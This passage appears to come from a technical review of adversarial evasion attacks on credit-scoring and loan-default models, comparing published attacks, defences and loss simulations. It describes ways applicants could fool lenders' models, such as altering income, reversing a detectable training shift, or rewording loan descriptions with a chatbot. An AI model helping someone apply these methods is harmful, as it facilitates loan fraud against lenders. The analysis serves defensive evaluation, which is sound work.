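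The same researchers tried adding artificial rules between features, which give the attacker more conditions to meet. They say this works as well as retraining, but on Lending Club a defence that works as well as retraining would still let most attacks through.

### Lending Club models under stronger attacks

The genetic search is slow, so Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, run a faster method first and use the genetic search only if the faster one fails. The faster method is a version of PGD that subtracts a penalty for every broken rule. After each step it recalculates any feature that a formula determines, such as the monthly payment when the term changes. It halves its step size when progress stalls, and it starts once from the original application and once from a random point nearby.

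*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses the combined attack to compare more than 200 models across five datasets. The table gives its Lending Club results for five neural networks designed for tabular data. Each figure is the share of defaulted loans that the model would have refused. Applications that break a data rule count as refused.

| Network | No defence, no attack | No defence, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
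|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Before the attack, the five networks perform almost equally well. Under attack, four of them reject fewer than one bad loan in twelve, while STG still rejects more than half. STG learns to switch off unneeded features, so it may depend less on the ones the attack can change.

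Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much more resistant to attack but did little for VIME. It badly damaged the other two models, and TabNet ended up approving every bad loan, with or without an attack. A lender that assumed the training would help could have made its model far worse.

The measure also leaves out good borrowers, so a model that refused everyone would score 100% in every column. TabTransformer's score without an attack rises from 69.5% to 73.9%, but the model may simply have become stricter with all applicants, including those who would have repaid.

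### Foundation models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on a huge number of artificial tables. A lender gives it a new application and a set of past loans with their outcomes, called the context, and the model makes a prediction without further training. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the combined attack on two of these models in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, giving each a context of up to 10,000 loans. On Lending Club data, the share of bad loans refused fell from 59.7% to 9.0% for TabPFNv2 and from 59.6% to 10.2% for TabICL. It fell from 67.9% to 10.3% for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, so the newer models were about equally vulnerable.

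A random forest did better under direct attack and still refused 27.5% of the applications. But when the researchers reused applications they had designed to fool VIME, the forest refused only 6.5%. It had looked stronger partly because the direct attack missed some of its weaknesses. The bank's model is also a random forest, so the search that found an 8.45% success rate may have missed many other ways to fool it.

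An attacker who reuses attacks in this way doesn't need to see the lender's model, but still needs suitable data. Attacks built on a copy of TabPFNv2 that used a tenth of the lender's context cut the share of bad loans the lender's model refused only to 46.0%, on average. With a different sample of 10,000 loans from the same lender, the share fell to 32.6%. Lending Club published its loan records, but most lenders keep theirs private.

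The defence that worked best gave the model examples of manipulation without changing its weights. Djilani and colleagues replaced loans in the context with manipulated versions that kept their true outcomes, so that the model could compare new applications with them. Under attack, TabPFNv2 then refused 41.2% of bad loans and TabICL refused 39.6%, compared with 12.0% and 20.4% when the models' weights were retrained instead.

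The defence barely changed TabPFNv2's AUC on unaltered applications, which went from 0.712 to 0.710. For 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom would default, the reported figures imply that the undefended model refuses about 234 good borrowers and the defended one about 242. If all 200 future defaulters attacked, the undefended model would refuse about 18 of them and the defended one about 82. Losing eight more good customers per 1,000 applicants is a small loss if attacks are common, but the defended model would still approve about 118 bad loans.

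The strength of the attack used in training mattered a great deal. With a context prepared using only the fast gradient method, TabPFNv2 refused 42.0% of bad loans under that method but only 14.7% under the full attack.

This casts some doubt on a more recent result from Zeng and colleagues, whose attack on Lending Club loans also obeys the data's rules. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows how well a model picks out bad loans. Random guessing scores about 0.20 when a fifth of loans are bad. Their neural network scored 0.308 without an attack and 0.105 under one, close to the lowest possible score. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316, higher than the undefended model's score without an attack. The attack used ten gradient steps and no genetic search, so a stronger one might undo part of that recovery.

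*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets after adding useless columns, corrupting training examples or transforming features. TabPFN kept a small average lead throughout, but the study adds little on evasion because none of these changes resembles an applicant altering answers to get a loan.

### Carrying a change through to computed features

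A loan's monthly payment is easy to recalculate because it depends only on other entries in the same application. Banks also use features that depend on many separate records, such as a customer's average balance over 30 days. If an attack changes that average directly, the new value may not match any possible account history.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. In their example, a card's spending over the past hour totals $1,200, including a current payment of $100. If a fraudster cuts the payment to $50, the total has to fall to $1,150. Starting from a chosen total and finding payments that would produce it is much harder. To raise the number of payments in the past 24 hours from 5 to 12, an attacker would have to find seven more payments to move into that period,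 which would change other totals as well.

Melo and colleagues therefore change only the raw data and then update everything computed from it. They recalculate simple sums exactly but estimate the other totals, because recalculating all of them would be too slow during training. They use past averages to estimate totals that cover many payments and small prediction models for those that cover few.

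The same thing happens in lending. Suppose an applicant with a monthly salary of $3,000 and no other deposits gets a friend to transfer $500 three days before applying. The balance rises by $500, but the 30-day average rises by only $50, and salary falls from 100% of the month's deposits to 86%. If the model treats irregular deposits as a sign of risk, the transfer could hurt the application more than it helps. A laboratory attack that raised only the balance would exaggerate the benefit.

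Treating every summary feature as unchangeable, as the overdraft study did, can cause the opposite error. Customers can't directly edit a 30-day average, but they can influence the next one through their transactions. Someone who plans a few weeks ahead may control more than 16 of the bank's 46 features.

When Melo and colleagues trained their model on attacks that had gone through all the calculations, its performance on unaltered payments fell by 4% to 7%. Without that training, moderate attacks reduced performance by about 30%, and very aggressive ones left the model no better than guessing. These figures are for card fraud and may not apply to credit scoring, where most applicants have far fewer chances to try again.

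### When a rule costs the applicant something

The attacks in these studies have to learn or obey rules that real applicants often satisfy without trying. If a lender asks for income and works out the debt ratio itself, the two will always agree, even if the income is false. Checking such a rule stops crude software but doesn't catch an applicant who simply lies about income. Looking for extreme values doesn't help much either. When Zeng and colleagues limited every number to within three standard deviations of the average, their model's score under attack stayed at 0.105. Niewzwaag and colleagues, who call their own peer-to-peer lending attacks stylised, suggest testing models together with rules and verification checks.

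A rule raises the cost of evasion most when it compares information from different sources. If the lender compares the $4,000 income in the invented application with salary payments in the applicant's bank account, the applicant needs a forged bank statement as well as a false answer. This adds less to the cost as forgery gets cheaper. Even if the lender gets the account data directly from the bank, the applicant could arrange monthly payments that look like a salary.

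## Defending models trained on peer-to-peer loans

On a peer-to-peer platform, investors lend to individuals online, and the platform grades each borrower to set the interest rate. Even a borrower who would have gotten the loan anyway can get a lower rate by giving a false answer. Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018) report in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* that moving one grade on Lending Club's seven-grade scale could change the rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. On a three-year, $10,000 loan at 15%, a cut of 2 points saves the borrower about $350, and a cut of 5 points about $860.

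Applicants may be able to get the saving just by changing the income they enter. *Predicting Loan Repayment* (2024) analyzes a public file of 396,030 Lending Club loans and shows that the platform had not verified the borrower's income on 32% of them.

### A copy of the grading system

Lending Club kept its grading formula private, so Sarkar and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the grades on 421,095 applications from 2015. The network got 94.46% of the test grades right. The researchers then changed its 44 numerical features by an average of 1.3% each, which made the network misgrade 95% of applications.

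Applicants could not make most of those changes. One of the 44 features is the FICO score, which an applicant cannot raise from 700 to 709 by entering a different number. Sarkar and colleagues also counted any wrong grade as a success. In their printed example, changes of up to 4% in three features move an applicant from grade A to grade B, which would make the loan more expensive.

The researchers' simplest attack is more realistic. They changed one feature at a time by a fixed percentage, found that the ratio of the loan to the applicant's income changed the grade most often, and then altered only that ratio. Ordinary rounding can change it. For example, someone who earns $58,500 and writes $60,000 lowers the ratio on a $10,000 loan from 17.1% to 16.7%. This attack needs no access to the model's gradient, and it became much more successful when the researchers added a second feature.

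A network trained against one attack could still fail against another, so Sarkar and colleagues trained against five attacks and the unaltered data together. After each round, their method gives more weight to whichever condition i the model has handled worst:

weight of i ∝ e^(η × total past loss on i)

The parameter η controls how fast the weights change. If the first round's loss is 0.5 under one attack and 1.0 under another, and η is 1, the attacks get 38% and 62% of the weight in the next round. After ten rounds, the defence picks one of the ten resulting networks at random for each prediction.

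The defense raised accuracy under the worst attack from 50% to 70%, which still left 30% of applications misgraded. In theory, the method guarantees a loss close to the best achievable, plus an error of up to √(2 ln m / T) for m conditions and T rounds. With six conditions and ten rounds, that error is 0.6, as large as the entire measured loss. The theory therefore guarantees little here, and the evidence for the improvement is experimental.

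### Four attacks on the same loans

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested whether models that predict default, rather than a grade, remain accurate when applicants change their answers. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, a type of neural network that learns how much weight to give each input when processing the others.

Two of the four attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). A third, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that moves an application across the cutoff. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, sets randomly chosen numbers to their lowest or highest value and swaps categories such as the loan purpose, so it resembles careless data entry more than evasion.

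The undefended logistic regression gave these results:

| Test applications | AUC | Defaulters refused | Repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.904 | 75.8% | 83.9% |
| FGSM or PGD | 0.862 | 65.0% | 83.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.870 | 56.2% | 83.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.861 | 73.7% | 80.6% |

FGSM and PGD give the same result because the gradient of a logistic regression always points the same way, so many small steps end up where one large step does. The share of repayers approved stays at 83.9% under the first three attacks because those attacks alter only the applications of future defaulters, while salt-and-pepper noise affects everyone's.

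Each test covered about 62,600 applications. FGSM got 1,335 more defaulters approved and DeepFool got 2,411 more, yet AUC fell further under FGSM. FGSM changes every defaulter's application by the same amount, including those already approved and those too far below the cutoff to be approved, and this moves them past many repayers in the ranking. DeepFool changes an application only enough to reach the cutoff. A lender that chose a model by its AUC under attack would therefore worry more about FGSM, even though DeepFool got more defaulters approved. However, DeepFool had the advantage of no fixed attack budget.

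A false income could probably do more than the attacks show. The researchers kept the interest rate and Lending Club's own grade fixed, although both are features of the model. A real applicant would state the false income before the platform set either, and Sarkar and colleagues' results suggest that doing so could improve the grade as well.

### Why the models did better under attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues then retrained the models on a mixture of unaltered and attacked applications. When the training used FGSM or PGD, AUC under that same attack rose to between 0.947 and 0.980, above the roughly 0.90 that undefended models scored on unaltered applications. Models trained and tested on DeepFool or on salt-and-pepper noise scored only 0.863 to 0.907. The table shows AUC for models trained with no defence, with FGSM, and with a mixture of all four attacks.

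| Model | Training | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No defence | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Logistic regression | FGSM | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.855 |
| Logistic regression | Mixed | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |
| Neural network | No defence | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| Neural network | FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
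| Neural network | Mixed | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.898 | 0.867 |
| Transformer | No defence | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Transformer | FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| Transformer | Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The FGSM-trained transformer refused 94.4% of the defaulters who altered their applications but only 68.4% of those who did not, so a defaulter facing this model would do better to tell the truth. Altering an application should not make a defaulter easier to identify. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the changeable features by a fixed amount, which the retrained model learns to recognise. Since only defaulters' applications contain this shift, it reveals who defaulted.

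The FGSM-trained logistic regression has an AUC of 0.898 on unaltered applications and a reported AUC of 0.947 under attack, so the attack made defaulters easier to identify. An attacker who knew the defended model would notice this and could leave the applications unaltered instead. The AUC under the best possible attack is therefore at most 0.898, and the reported 0.947 does not measure the worst case.

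The altered applications used to test the FGSM-trained logistic regression must have been designed to fool a different model, presumably the undefended one. An FGSM step that uses a logistic regression's own weights can only lower a defaulter's predicted risk, so it could not have raised the share of defaulters refused. That share rose from 71.0% without the attack to 86.8% with it. The test therefore shows how the defended model handles an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

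The same algebra shows how an applicant could get around the defense. Let δ be the shift used in training and w the defended model's weights. Adding δ to an application changes the total inside the logistic formula by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change in its feature. This shift led to more refusals, so w·δ must be positive. Half the shift therefore raises the total by half as much, while the opposite shift, −δ, lowers it by w·δ and makes refusal less likely.

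Suppose w·δ is 0.5 and a defaulter's unaltered application has a predicted PD of 20%, just above the earlier 16.7% cutoff:

| What the applicant does | Predicted PD | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 20.0% | Refuse |
| Makes the change used in training | 29.2% | Refuse |
| Makes half of that change | 24.3% | Refuse |
| Makes the opposite change | 13.2% | Approve |

If the attack used in training raised income and lowered debts, the opposite change would mean claiming less income or more debt, within the features' allowed ranges. It would be strange for a lender to reward that. A neural network or transformer doesn't have to respond in proportion to the size of a shift, so it could learn to flag a shift of 0.1 and still miss one of 0.05.

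DeepFool partly tests how a defense handles applicants who vary their changes, because it moves each application by a different amount. Training on FGSM raised the neural network's AUC by 0.079 under FGSM but by only 0.013 under DeepFool, and it slightly lowered the AUC of all three models under salt-and-pepper noise. Niewzwaag and colleagues believe the smaller gains from training on DeepFool reflect real robustness near the cutoff, and they recommend mixed training when a lender doesn't know what attack to expect. Mixed training gave the most even results, but its best scores still come from recognizing the FGSM shift. A better test would use new attacks designed against each defended model and vary their size.

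FGSM training also changes decisions about honest applicants. Niewzwaag and colleagues report that it raised the transformer's accuracy on unaltered applications from 82.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy rose because the model approved more people, including about 2,300 more repayers and about 920 more defaulters per test. That is 2.5 good loans for each extra bad one, but the lender needs five to break even on the $10,000 loan described earlier, so the extra approvals would lose money. AUC fell by only 0.004, so the lender could recover most of this loss by choosing a new cutoff.

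### Ten zip codes for 396,030 borrowers

Niewzwaag and colleagues got an AUC of 0.904 from a plain logistic regression, which is unusually high for Lending Club loans. Nortey, Asante-Koranteng and colleagues (2026), in *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction*, reached 0.80 on these loans by combining several tuned models. K-Dense's *Leakage-Free Out-of-Time Prediction of Consumer Loan Default* (2026), a technology vendor's report, gives 0.708 for boosted trees that used only information available when Lending Club made the loan. K-Dense trained the trees on loans made up to 2014 and tested them on loans from 2015, which is harder than testing on a random sample from the same years. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) also describes the task as difficult, unless the model can see the total that the borrower eventually paid.

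The zip code may explain it. *Predicting Loan Repayment* analyses a file that matches theirs in the number of loans and even in the number of missing values for credit use. The file's addresses look computer-generated. Lending Club's data dictionary lists only the first three digits of a borrower's zip code, but this file has complete street addresses, such as one on "Michelle Gateway" in "Mendozaberg", Oklahoma. The zip code 05113 appears in South Dakota, West Virginia and Utah, and all 396,030 borrowers share ten zip codes.

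Zip codes assigned at random would be useless for predicting default. If whoever created the addresses assigned some codes only to defaulters and others only to repayers, a model could read the outcome straight from the address. Suppose the codes gave away the outcome for 43% of each group, and the model ranked the other borrowers with an AUC of 0.71. AUC compares pairs, and only 0.57 × 0.57, or 32%, of the defaulter–repayer pairs would have no giveaway on either side. The overall AUC would be

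1 − 0.32 × (1 − 0.71) = 0.91

which is very close to the reported score.

Salt-and-pepper noise provides indirect evidence. It was the only one of the four attacks that replaced one category with another, including zip codes, and it lowered AUC about as much as FGSM did. When Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated their study on loans from another platform, using the borrower's state instead of the zip code, the same noise lowered AUC by less than 0.01.

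None of this proves that the zip codes reveal whether a loan was repaid. Counting the defaults in each of the ten zip codes would settle the question, but neither Niewzwaag and colleagues nor *Predicting Loan Repayment* reports those counts. The notebook's neural network used the zip codes and still predicted repayment for every test loan. However, it evidently learned nothing from the other features either, so its failure isn't good evidence against a leak.

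A leak would distort the results on defence as well as the headline score. The gradient attacks could not change the zip code, because a step of 0.1 on a yes/no column would produce an impossible fraction. The model would therefore have kept its best predictor throughout the attack and looked much more robust than one that had to rely on income and debts. Adversarial training could also have made the model rely less on income and debts with almost no loss in performance, which would explain why the defence seemed to have so little downside.

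### The same test on Prosper loans

The second platform was Prosper, another American peer-to-peer lender. Niewzwaag and colleagues kept the models, attacks and training the same. Each test covered only about 3,900 loans, so the results are noisier. However, the models' AUC of 0.70 to 0.71 without an attack is much more typical of consumer lending.

| Model | No defence, unaltered | No defence, FGSM | No defence, DeepFool | FGSM training, unaltered | FGSM training, FGSM |
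|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.702 | 0.666 | 0.635 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Neural network | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.545 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| Transformer | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.638 | 0.699 | 0.712 |

The undefended neural network was far more fragile on the Prosper data. FGSM removed 56% of its improvement over guessing, compared with only 7% on the Lending Club data, and DeepFool removed 77%. A lender estimating how vulnerable its own model might be should give the Prosper figures more weight.

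Relative to its score on unaltered data, logistic regression lost the least under FGSM and nearly tied with the transformer for the smallest loss under DeepFool. FGSM training restored these two models' scores under FGSM to about their level without an attack, which is the most a defence could be expected to do. The neural network's jump to 0.811 looks like another case of a model detecting the shift.

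Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that their main findings carried over to Prosper. On both datasets, training a model against one kind of attack protected it best against that attack and only weakly against other kinds. However, salt-and-pepper noise was among the most damaging attacks on the Lending Club data but nearly harmless on Prosper.

### Switching models when an application looks altered

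Detecting an attack can still be useful if the lender handles suspect applications separately. *Explaining to defend* (Straus, Andreev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two models for peer-to-peer loans, an ordinary one and one with adversarial training. The system examines how the features contributed to each prediction and sends applications that look altered to the adversarially trained model. The ordinary model handles the rest.

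The contributions are SHAP values, which are based on a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result. The method adds the features to a prediction one at a time, in different orders, and averages the change that each feature makes. Suppose the average PD is 20% and an applicant's is 12%. If income is added first, it lowers the PD by 6 points, and debts then lower it by 2. If debts are added first, they lower it by 3 points, and income then lowers it by 5. The SHAP values are therefore −5.5 points for income and −2.5 for debts, which together account for the 8-point difference. An applicant who has inflated one answer may have a combination of contributions that is rare among honest applicants.

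The switch raised AUC on unaltered applications by 0.0541 compared with adversarial training alone, and was equally robust under attack. The gain depends on how much accuracy the robust model loses. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' tests on Lending Club loans, adversarial training lowered AUC on unaltered applications by less than 0.01, so a switch could have recovered very little.

A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that refuses every suspicious application, because the applicant still gets a decision from a working model. A missed attack is more serious because it goes to the model with no defence, which is easier to fool. Like a model that recognises a fixed shift, the switch may miss an applicant who makes a smaller or less typical change.

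The explanations also take some computing. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, give a formula for the number of times the method has to run the model for each application:

runs ≈ T × (M + 1) × B

T is the number of orders tried, M is the number of features, and B is the number of typical applications used to fill in missing values. With 4 orders, 21 features and 5 typical applications, the method needs 440 runs. These are quick for a logistic regression but take a lot of computation for a large language model.

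### Rewording the loan description

Some peer-to-peer lending platforms let borrowers describe in their own words why they need the money. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, studied transformers that use this text to predict default. They found that small changes to a description could substantially alter the prediction, even though the meaning stayed the same. An invented example of such a change is replacing "I want to combine my credit card debts" with "I would like to consolidate my card balances".

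This kind of evasion is unusual because the applicant doesn't have to say anything false. Both sentences are true, so checking documents or comparing entries would find nothing wrong. The only real obstacle is knowing which wording the model scores higher, and a chatbot can supply many versions to try.

A borrower's wording can lead the lender to charge too little or too much. To break even on the earlier $10,000 loan, the lender must earn $1,059 if the loan is repaid at a PD of 15%, or $818 at 12%. If a borrower with a true PD of 15% changes the wording and lowers the predicted PD to 12%, the lender charges $241 too little. If a borrower with a true PD of 12% happens to use wording that the model associates with 15%, the lender charges $241 too much, and the borrower may go to a competitor.

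Schwab and Kriebel tested two defences. The first, adversarial training on altered descriptions, made the predictions more stable without making them less accurate. The second, topic modelling, replaces the exact words with an estimate of what the text is about, such as 70% debt consolidation and 30% medical bills, so the two sentences about credit cards should get nearly the same values. It also lets lenders see which topics raise or lower a prediction. However, an applicant could still change the topic by giving a false reason for the loan.

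In the economic analysis, robust models reduced mispricing and improved outcomes for both lenders and borrowers. Borrowers can benefit as a group because honest applicants are no longer charged more because of an unlucky choice of words, but a borrower who had found the right phrase and paid $241 less than the risk justified would be worse off.

### Language models as judges of credit risk

A lender could also skip training and use a general-purpose language model to assess applications. AlMarri and colleagues tried this with versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen that have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are small and dated by the standards of late 2026. Each model was given the details of a Lending Club loan and produced an estimate of the probability that the borrower would repay, with a short explanation. The researchers compared the results with those of boosted trees trained on past loans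 using LightGBM. They left out the address, so the artificial zip codes can't have affected the comparison.

The language models picked out some of the main signs of financial risk, but they ranked the features quite differently from LightGBM. Their explanations were also unreliable. When the researchers asked each model whether a feature would help an application, hurt it or make no difference, the answer often did not match the feature's actual effect on the model's estimates, as measured by SHAP values.

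AlMarri and colleagues did not test manipulation, and they removed the job title and the loan title, the two entries where applicants could write freely. A lender that kept those entries would have to consider the kind of rewording Schwab and Kriebel studied. Because the model's explanations are unreliable, an applicant who asked it which answers matter might change one that has no effect on the decision, and a lender that asked might verify that answer and leave a more influential one unchecked.

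## Two simulations of expected loss under attack

The tests on peer-to-peer loans measured the damage from attacks in AUC and wrong decisions, not in money. Two December 2025 papers by Baviskar, an independent researcher, measure it as expected loss. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* reports that an attack raised a portfolio's expected loss by about 5%. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* reports a rise of 212.5%, or $3.34 million on 10,000 loans.

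Both papers calculate loss from the PDs that the model predicts after the attack, and the attacks make many reliable borrowers look like future defaulters. Neither figure therefore measures how much money a lender would lose to evaders.

### How the two papers calculate loss

| | Portfolio simulation | Lending Club simulation (calm markets) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An unnamed credit default dataset | Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 |
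| Model | Small neural network | Boosted trees |
| Attack budget | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| AUC before and after the attack | 0.735 and 0.658 | 1.000 and 0.955 |
| Expected loss before and after | 15,071 and 15,841 units | $157.12 and $491.03 per loan |
| LGD and EAD | Not stated | Not stated |

The Lending Club simulation uses this formula:

Expected loss per loan = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ × LGD × EADᵢ

N is the number of loans and pᵢ is the predicted PD of loan i. The portfolio simulation sums the same products without dividing by N. In both simulations, the attack affects the result only by changing pᵢ. The borrowers repay or default as they did before, and the total includes applicants whom a lender would refuse.

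An LGD and EAD that are the same for every loan cancel out of a percentage change in expected loss, so their unstated values can't explain much of the gap between 5% and 212.5%. Those percentages are essentially changes in the average predicted PD.

### Where the extra $334 per loan comes from

Without an attack, the Lending Club model is almost always right, so its average predicted PD must be close to the actual default rate of 17.4%. Dividing the expected loss without an attack, $157.12, by 0.174 gives a loss of about $903 per default. At that rate, the expected loss of $491.03 under attack implies an average predicted PD of 54%, about three times the actual default rate.

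The error rates also support this. The attack raised the share of defaulters that the model missed from 0.9% to 2.3%, but it also led the model to flag 49.9% of repayers as defaulters. For every 10,000 loans, the model would miss about 24 more defaulters and wrongly flag roughly 4,100 repayers. At $903 each, the extra missed defaulters would cost the lender about $22,000, less than 1% of the $3.34 million. Missing a defaulter also lowers that person's predicted PD and so reduces the total expected loss, although Baviskar attributes the rise to missed defaulters.

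The results fit fixed PD cutoffs of 50%, 90% and 95% much better than the cutoffs the paper describes. It says that these error rates use the median predicted risk as the cutoff, and that two stricter cutoffs flag the riskiest 10% and 5% of loans. These descriptions can't be right, because 348 of the 2,000 test loans defaulted. Flagging the riskiest 10%, or 200 loans, would miss at least 148 defaulters, which is 43% of them, but the paper reports 2.9%.

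The dollar amounts are also doubtful. The paper gives the 95th percentile of losses as 0.4477, which can't be in dollars. It would fit an LGD of 45% multiplied by a PD of 99.5%, with the loan amount left out. In that case, the average EAD would be about $2,000. The average loan in the Lending Club file that Niewzwaag and colleagues used was about $14,100, and with loans of that size the same predictions would produce an increase about seven times as large.

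The 95th percentile barely moved under attack, and Baviskar concludes that extreme losses are less sensitive than average ones. A simpler explanation is that the percentile had almost no room to rise, because about 17% of borrowers had a predicted PD close to 100% before the attack.

### Why one increase is so much larger

The attack damaged the ranking more in the portfolio simulation (AUC fell by 0.078) than in the Lending Club simulation (0.045), but predicted loss rose far less in the portfolio simulation. The drop in AUC therefore does not indicate how much predicted loss will rise in dollars.

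The Lending Club attack had a budget of 0.1, twice the 0.05 used in the portfolio simulation, but the two budgets may not be comparable. Baviskar measured features in standard deviations for the portfolio simulation, so its budget would allow a change of about $3,100 in a Lending Club income. The Lending Club paper does not state its units. If it used raw values, its budget would allow a change of ten cents in income.

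The gap more likely arose because the Lending Club model used information about what happened after the loan began. An AUC of 1.0000 is not believable for predicting default from an application. In *PaMIR*, a benchmark of 19 public credit datasets, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) got an AUC of only about 0.69 on Lending Club loans after removing information a lender would not have when deciding.

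They also measured the effect of leaving such information in. For loans from Bondora, a European peer-to-peer platform, the 46 features available at application gave an AUC of 0.768. Another 31 columns recorded later events, such as recoveries after a default. Only one of these was accurate enough on its own for a simple check to catch it. If a researcher removes that column, the other 30 together still predict every outcome perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000.

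Lending Club's files contain similar columns. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) removed the last payment date, the last payment amount and the fee for collecting a debt after the lender had written it off. *The Challenger* (2025) also excluded information recorded after the loan was issued. Baviskar instead attributes the perfect score to "the high separability of the sampled features" and treats it as a clean baseline for the attack.

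The attack method is another problem. Boosted trees have no gradient, so Baviskar estimated one by changing each feature by 0.0001 and checking whether the prediction moved. A tree's prediction changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's split points, so most of these changes would have no effect. Zeng and colleagues don't count gradient attacks on trees as valid tests of robustness.

A collection fee could be an exception. It is zero on a loan that never defaulted, and a tree may split loans at zero. Raising the fee by a few cents would then make a repayer look like someone whose debt had gone to collectors. This would explain why the attack turned so many repayers into apparent defaulters and so few defaulters into apparent repayers. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't list the model's features. If it is right, the attack changed records that don't exist when a person applies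 for a loan.

### Predicted and actual losses can move in opposite directions

Even a model with no leaked information can give a misleading loss figure. Suppose 100 applicants apply for the earlier $10,000 loan, on which a default costs the lender $6,000. The predicted PD is 15% for each of the 80 who will repay and 40% for each of the 20 who will default, so the average is 20%.

An untargeted attack that moves every prediction five points the wrong way raises the repayers' predictions from 15% to 20% and lowers the defaulters' from 40% to 35%. The average rises from 20% to 23%. If only the defaulters manipulate their applications, the repayers' predictions stay at 15% and the average falls from 20% to 19%.

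Now suppose the lender charges enough interest to earn $3,600 on a repaid loan, which makes its break-even cutoff 37.5%. It refuses all 20 defaulters when nobody manipulates and approves them all under either attack.

| | Average predicted PD | Predicted loss on all 100 applicants | Defaulters approved | Actual loss from defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 20% | $120,000 | 0 | $0 |
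| Every prediction moves the wrong way | 23% | $138,000 | 20 | $120,000 |
| Only defaulters manipulate | 19% | $114,000 | 20 | $120,000 |

The lender loses $120,000 under either attack, but the predicted loss rises by 15% in one case and falls by 5% in the other. The example is tidier than real lending, where some defaulters would have low scores and get loans anyway. But the direction of the change doesn't depend on that. If the shift is s and the share of defaulters is d, the average PD changes by

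- s × (1 − 2d) when every prediction moves the wrong way
- −s × d when only defaulters manipulate

The first expression is positive whenever fewer than half of the borrowers would default, which is true of almost any group of applicants. An untargeted attack therefore tends to raise predicted loss simply because most people repay. If repayers also tried to look safer, the average in the example would fall to 15%.

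Targeted and untargeted attacks also had opposite effects in tests on real loans. When Niewzwaag and colleagues attacked their logistic regression with targeted changes, the number of predicted defaults fell from 17,232 to 15,947. Salt-and-pepper noise, which is untargeted, raised the number for all three types of model.

Expected loss is also a poor way to judge a defence, because a model can reduce it just by predicting lower PDs for everyone. Baviskar counts the reduction in expected loss under attack from adversarial training in the portfolio simulation as a benefit. The training raised AUC from 0.735 to 0.743 without an attack and from 0.658 to 0.666 with one, so the attack still lowered AUC by 0.077. Better evidence of a benefit is that predicted PDs under attack matched actual default rates more closely after the training.

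### Calm and stressed markets

The Lending Club paper's main question is whether attacks do more harm in bad economic times. Baviskar sorted the loans by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing. Loans from times when the index was below 15 counted as calm, those from times when it was above 20 counted as stressed, and the rest were left out. Baviskar then trained a separate model on each group.

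| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| Fall in AUC under attack | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Rise in missed defaulters, 50% cutoff | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Rise in missed defaulters, 90% cutoff | 4.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Rise in predicted loss per loan | $333.91 | $320.05 |

At the 50% cutoff, the attack got about 75 more defaulters approved per 10,000 loans in the stressed group, three times the increase in the calm group. But predicted dollar losses rose less in the stressed group than in the calm one, so a lender relying on those dollar figures would conclude that the calm group was more exposed.

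The evidence that stress itself makes models more fragile is weak. With 2,000 test loans in each group, the threefold difference is between about five extra missed defaulters in the calm group and 15 in the stressed group, and it disappears at the 90% cutoff. The calm model also had more data, 166,027 loans compared with 100,976 for the stressed model. The almost equal default rates suggest that the stressed period was not very stressful for borrowers. Sharp swings in share prices when a loan is made don't necessarily affect whether the borrower has a job two years later.

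### What this means for provisions and capital

Under rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), banks that rely on their own risk estimates use the same probability of default (PD) to calculate both expected loss and the capital they must hold against unexpected losses. An error in the PD therefore affects both.

If the Lending Club predictions were real, a lender with 10,000 loans would set aside $4.91 million instead of $1.57 million. The same people would default as before, so most of the additional $3.34 million would go unused. Evasion instead leads the lender to set aside too little. If ten evaders like the earlier one, with a predicted PD of 12% and a true PD of 30%, join 100 honest borrowers whose true PD is 12%, the lender sets aside $79,200 against a true expected loss of $90,000.

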